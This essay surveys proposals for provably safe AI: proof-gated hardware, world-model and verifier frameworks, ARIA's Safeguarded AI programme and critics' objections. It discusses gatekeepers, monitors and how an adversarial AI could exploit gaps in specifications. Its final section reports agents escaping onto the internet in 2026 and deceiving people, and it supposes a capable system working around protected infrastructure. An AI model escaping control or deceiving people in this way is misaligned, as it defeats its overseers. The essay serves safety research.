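In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes a way to avoid having to verify a neural network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to work out the algorithm it had learned, and turned that algorithm into Python code. They then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. The code can therefore replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has a perfect specification, unlike most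 tasks people give language models.

### Proofs at every gate

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a much larger plan in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human or greater ability. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so people should write down what a powerful AI must never do and run only systems that provably obey those rules.

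The plan extends proof-carrying code from programs to machines. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably compliant hardware" would operate only if certain formal rules were satisfied, and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. For example, an AI chip might work only in an approved place, stop after a set time or obey a remote off switch.

They illustrate this with terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. Under the proposal, required proofs would block every stage. The design program would release only designs that are provably safe for people, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without proofs of their own.

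Some of these gates are much easier to specify than others. A synthesiser that makes only DNA sequences signed by a regulator needs a rule about digital signatures, which engineers know how to verify, whereas a design program that produces only harmless molecules needs a rule about what molecules do to people.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and a group of co-authors that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a more general framework with three parts:

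- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model may contain two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes the probabilities are known, as with dice. In other cases nobody knows them, and the model must allow for a whole range of possibilities. A guarantee then looks roughly like this:

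```
for every world w that the model allows:
  the probability of harm in w, if the AI is used, is at most p
```

So the framework doesn't require a proof that nothing can ever go wrong. It also includes a scale of guarantees, from weakest to strongest, starting with no quantitative guarantee.

The choice of p matters more when somebody is trying to cause harm. If each order to a DNA synthesiser had a 1% chance of getting a dangerous sequence past the controls, someone who placed 100 independent orders would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Critics of the framework argue that only a probability extremely close to zero would be useful against determined attackers.

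### What a proof about a robot assumes

Consider a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits a box. It is moving at speed v, the box is d metres away, its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, and it needs T seconds to react. Elementary physics gives this theorem:

```
if    the brakes slow the robot at rate b or faster,
and   they engage within T seconds,
and   the box is at least d metres away and stays there,
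and   v × T + v² / (2b) < d,
then  the robot stops before it reaches the box
```

At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and b = 2, the robot needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres to stop. If the box is 1.5 metres away, it provably stops in time.

Now suppose there is oil on the floor and b is only 1. The robot needs 2.2 metres to stop, so it hits the box. The theorem is still true, but its first assumption was false. The engineers could allow for oil by proving the theorem for every b from 1 to 2. This wider assumption would make the guarantee more reliable but the robot less useful, because it would have to slow to about 1.6 metres per second whenever a box was 1.5 metres away, even on a dry floor.

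An assumption can also fail because the sensor misjudges the distance or a person steps into the path. A proof can include a model of the sensor or of people's walking speeds, but those models also need evidence from outside the proof. Someone who wanted the robot to crash could also pour the oil on purpose.

### The critics' objections

Critics point out that even today's most demanding users of formal verification prove only part of what a safe outcome depends on. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the logic of the design, but the landing also depended on the parachute, the weather and the physical condition of the electronics.

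The modelling problem is far worse for biology. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, with about two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complex. Simulating a body would also take data on its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, says that a proof about which DNA is harmful would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

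Another objection is that even if a synthesiser design were proved safe, a customer would still have to know that the machine in the laboratory followed that design, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Knowing which model is answering over the internet is harder still. Attestation helps with software, but it relies on secret keys and on the physical chip.

Critics also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. They accepted that it would help find proofs but saw little sign that it would supply accurate models of the world. AI systems have since written proofs about software on a scale that people never attempted, but there has been no comparable advance in complete models of human biology.

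### The replies, and a dispute about aircraft

Omohundro replies that engineers already rely on precise models of physical things. Millions of bridges stand because their designers follow rules about loads and materials, and an AI system could prove that its design follows the same rules. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

A sceptic answered that those rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand, whereas an AI system trying to make it fall could satisfy every written rule and exploit something the rules leave out. Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules wouldn't stop such an adversary. He concludes that engineers need stronger formal rules that cover deliberate attacks, but the critics say nobody knows how to write them.

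Defenders of the proposals say that critics are attacking a harder plan than the one proposed, because a DNA synthesiser needn't predict what a sequence would do to a body if it accepts only sequences that a regulator has already approved. This is a good reply for DNA synthesisers, but the regulator still has to decide what to approve, and a proof won't help much with that decision.

Both sides of the debate have used ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, as a test case. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and his colleagues published a formal verification of its advice in 2015. One defender of the proposals cites it as evidence that proofs about physical systems are a mature technology, held back mainly by cost and lack of awareness. A critic points out in reply that the proof assumed that aircraft follow the advice correctly and have no mechanical faults, and that the researchers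 needed simulations to examine some of the problems they found.

The paper supports a position between these two. Jeannin's team proved in which positions a piece of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how aircraft move. They then compared this result with the real system's advice and found cases where the two differed. The proof was useful even though it covered only part of the problem. But two aircraft are a favourable case, because their motion follows simple equations, engineers can measure how hard they climb, and "don't collide" is easy to express as a distance. A theorem about a chatbot's effect on an election would have none of these advantages.

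### How ARIA's programme changed course

The best-funded test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme in the United Kingdom. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, set it up under Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan, had the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety". ARIA (2024) divided the work into three areas: building mathematical tools, developing AI systems that could use them, and applying the results to real problems.

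ARIA wanted the programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, in areas such as energy, under mathematical guarantees. It hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's actions against a world model and a specification.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explains why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new general-purpose model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the programme wanted to develop. He had already told colleagues that he would probably fund none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

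Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme with Dalrymple, later became its director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for adapting AI models went to the tools instead. She also gives a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

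Cybersecurity now comes first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control sites. Many of these connections used to run over private wires and now run over the internet. He and Ammann both cite the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can resist attackers, and both expect AI to make such projects cheaper.

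The programme hasn't given up on the physical world. Ammann's plan includes energy grids and medical devices, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. For AI systems that control machines, the plan relies partly on certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose x measures how far a power grid's frequency is from its target. If someone can show that

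```
|next x|  <=  0.9 × |x|     for every x between -1 and 1
```

then a grid that starts within that range stays there and moves steadily closer to the target, and nobody has to simulate every possible future. An AI system can search for a suitable formula, which in practice would be more complicated than |x|. Checking it still requires a model of the grid and, if a neural network controls the grid, bounds on the network's output. The rounding problem comes back at that point.

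ARIA's change of course is weak evidence about whether the original idea would have worked, because neither of the stated reasons was a failed attempt to verify a world model. Rapid progress in AI made part of the plan easier, since the agency no longer had to build its own AI systems. But with less time and less hope of international agreement, ARIA chose to begin where specifications are clearest and earlier projects have succeeded. The critics also expected proofs to be most useful there.

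### Can anyone specify harm?

The two sides agree on much of the mathematics, so their disagreement is over what a proof can be about. Defenders of the proposals don't need to define all harm if a conservative rule is enough. Rules such as "make only approved sequences" and "keep the frequency within this range" are precise, and they prevent many accidents, though they also forbid some harmless actions.

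Other harms are hard to handle this way. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as showing a different event, so a rule against false statements or fake images would not exclude it. Ammann's plan suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI did nothing. This makes the baseline clearer, but somebody still has to define the outcome.

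Evidence from ordinary software is a reason for caution. Half of the human-written reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong, even though they covered only short programming exercises. ARIA also treats the question as open, and part of its programme studies how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

### Can anyone show that a world model is good enough?

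Some models, such as those used to design bridges, aircraft and electrical circuits, are accurate enough to rely on when lives are at risk. Engineers have tested these models for decades, know roughly where they stop working and add safety margins. No model of a human body or a society has a comparable record.

Even a well-tested model may fail against an attacker, because tests mostly sample the conditions that engineers expect. Rowhammer attacks, for example, caused a digital model of memory chips to fail, although it had worked in ordinary use. Omohundro uses this example to argue that engineers should model the layer beneath, the chip's electrical behaviour. That would help with Rowhammer, but a deeper model has its own assumptions, and no proof can show that the deepest model matches the world.

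Ammann's plan includes a partial safeguard, a monitor that raises an alarm when observations of the running system don't fit the model. In the warehouse, the monitor could detect that the robot was braking more slowly than predicted. The alarm would help the next time the robot met a box, but it might come too late for the first one.

### Are narrow proofs enough?

Omohundro has said his main concern is protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and doesn't expect to prove that a neural network always behaves well. Critics have few objections to this goal. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but says it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also thinks building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

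Tegmark's answer to competition is to outlaw AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling a drug without evidence of its risks. But regulators approve drugs using risk estimates from trials in people, not estimates derived from a model of the body. A similar law for AI might therefore accept test results, and companies could comply without proving anything.

The escapes of 2026 are the most direct evidence on whether narrow proofs would be enough. A verified gateway would probably have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet, but it would not have addressed leaked credentials or agents that deceive people. A more capable system could also avoid protected infrastructure by working through people or equipment outside it. ARIA's own plan depends on this not happening too soon. Ammann lists among the plan's open questions whether the most advanced models will remain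 reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much AI can help with verification depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.
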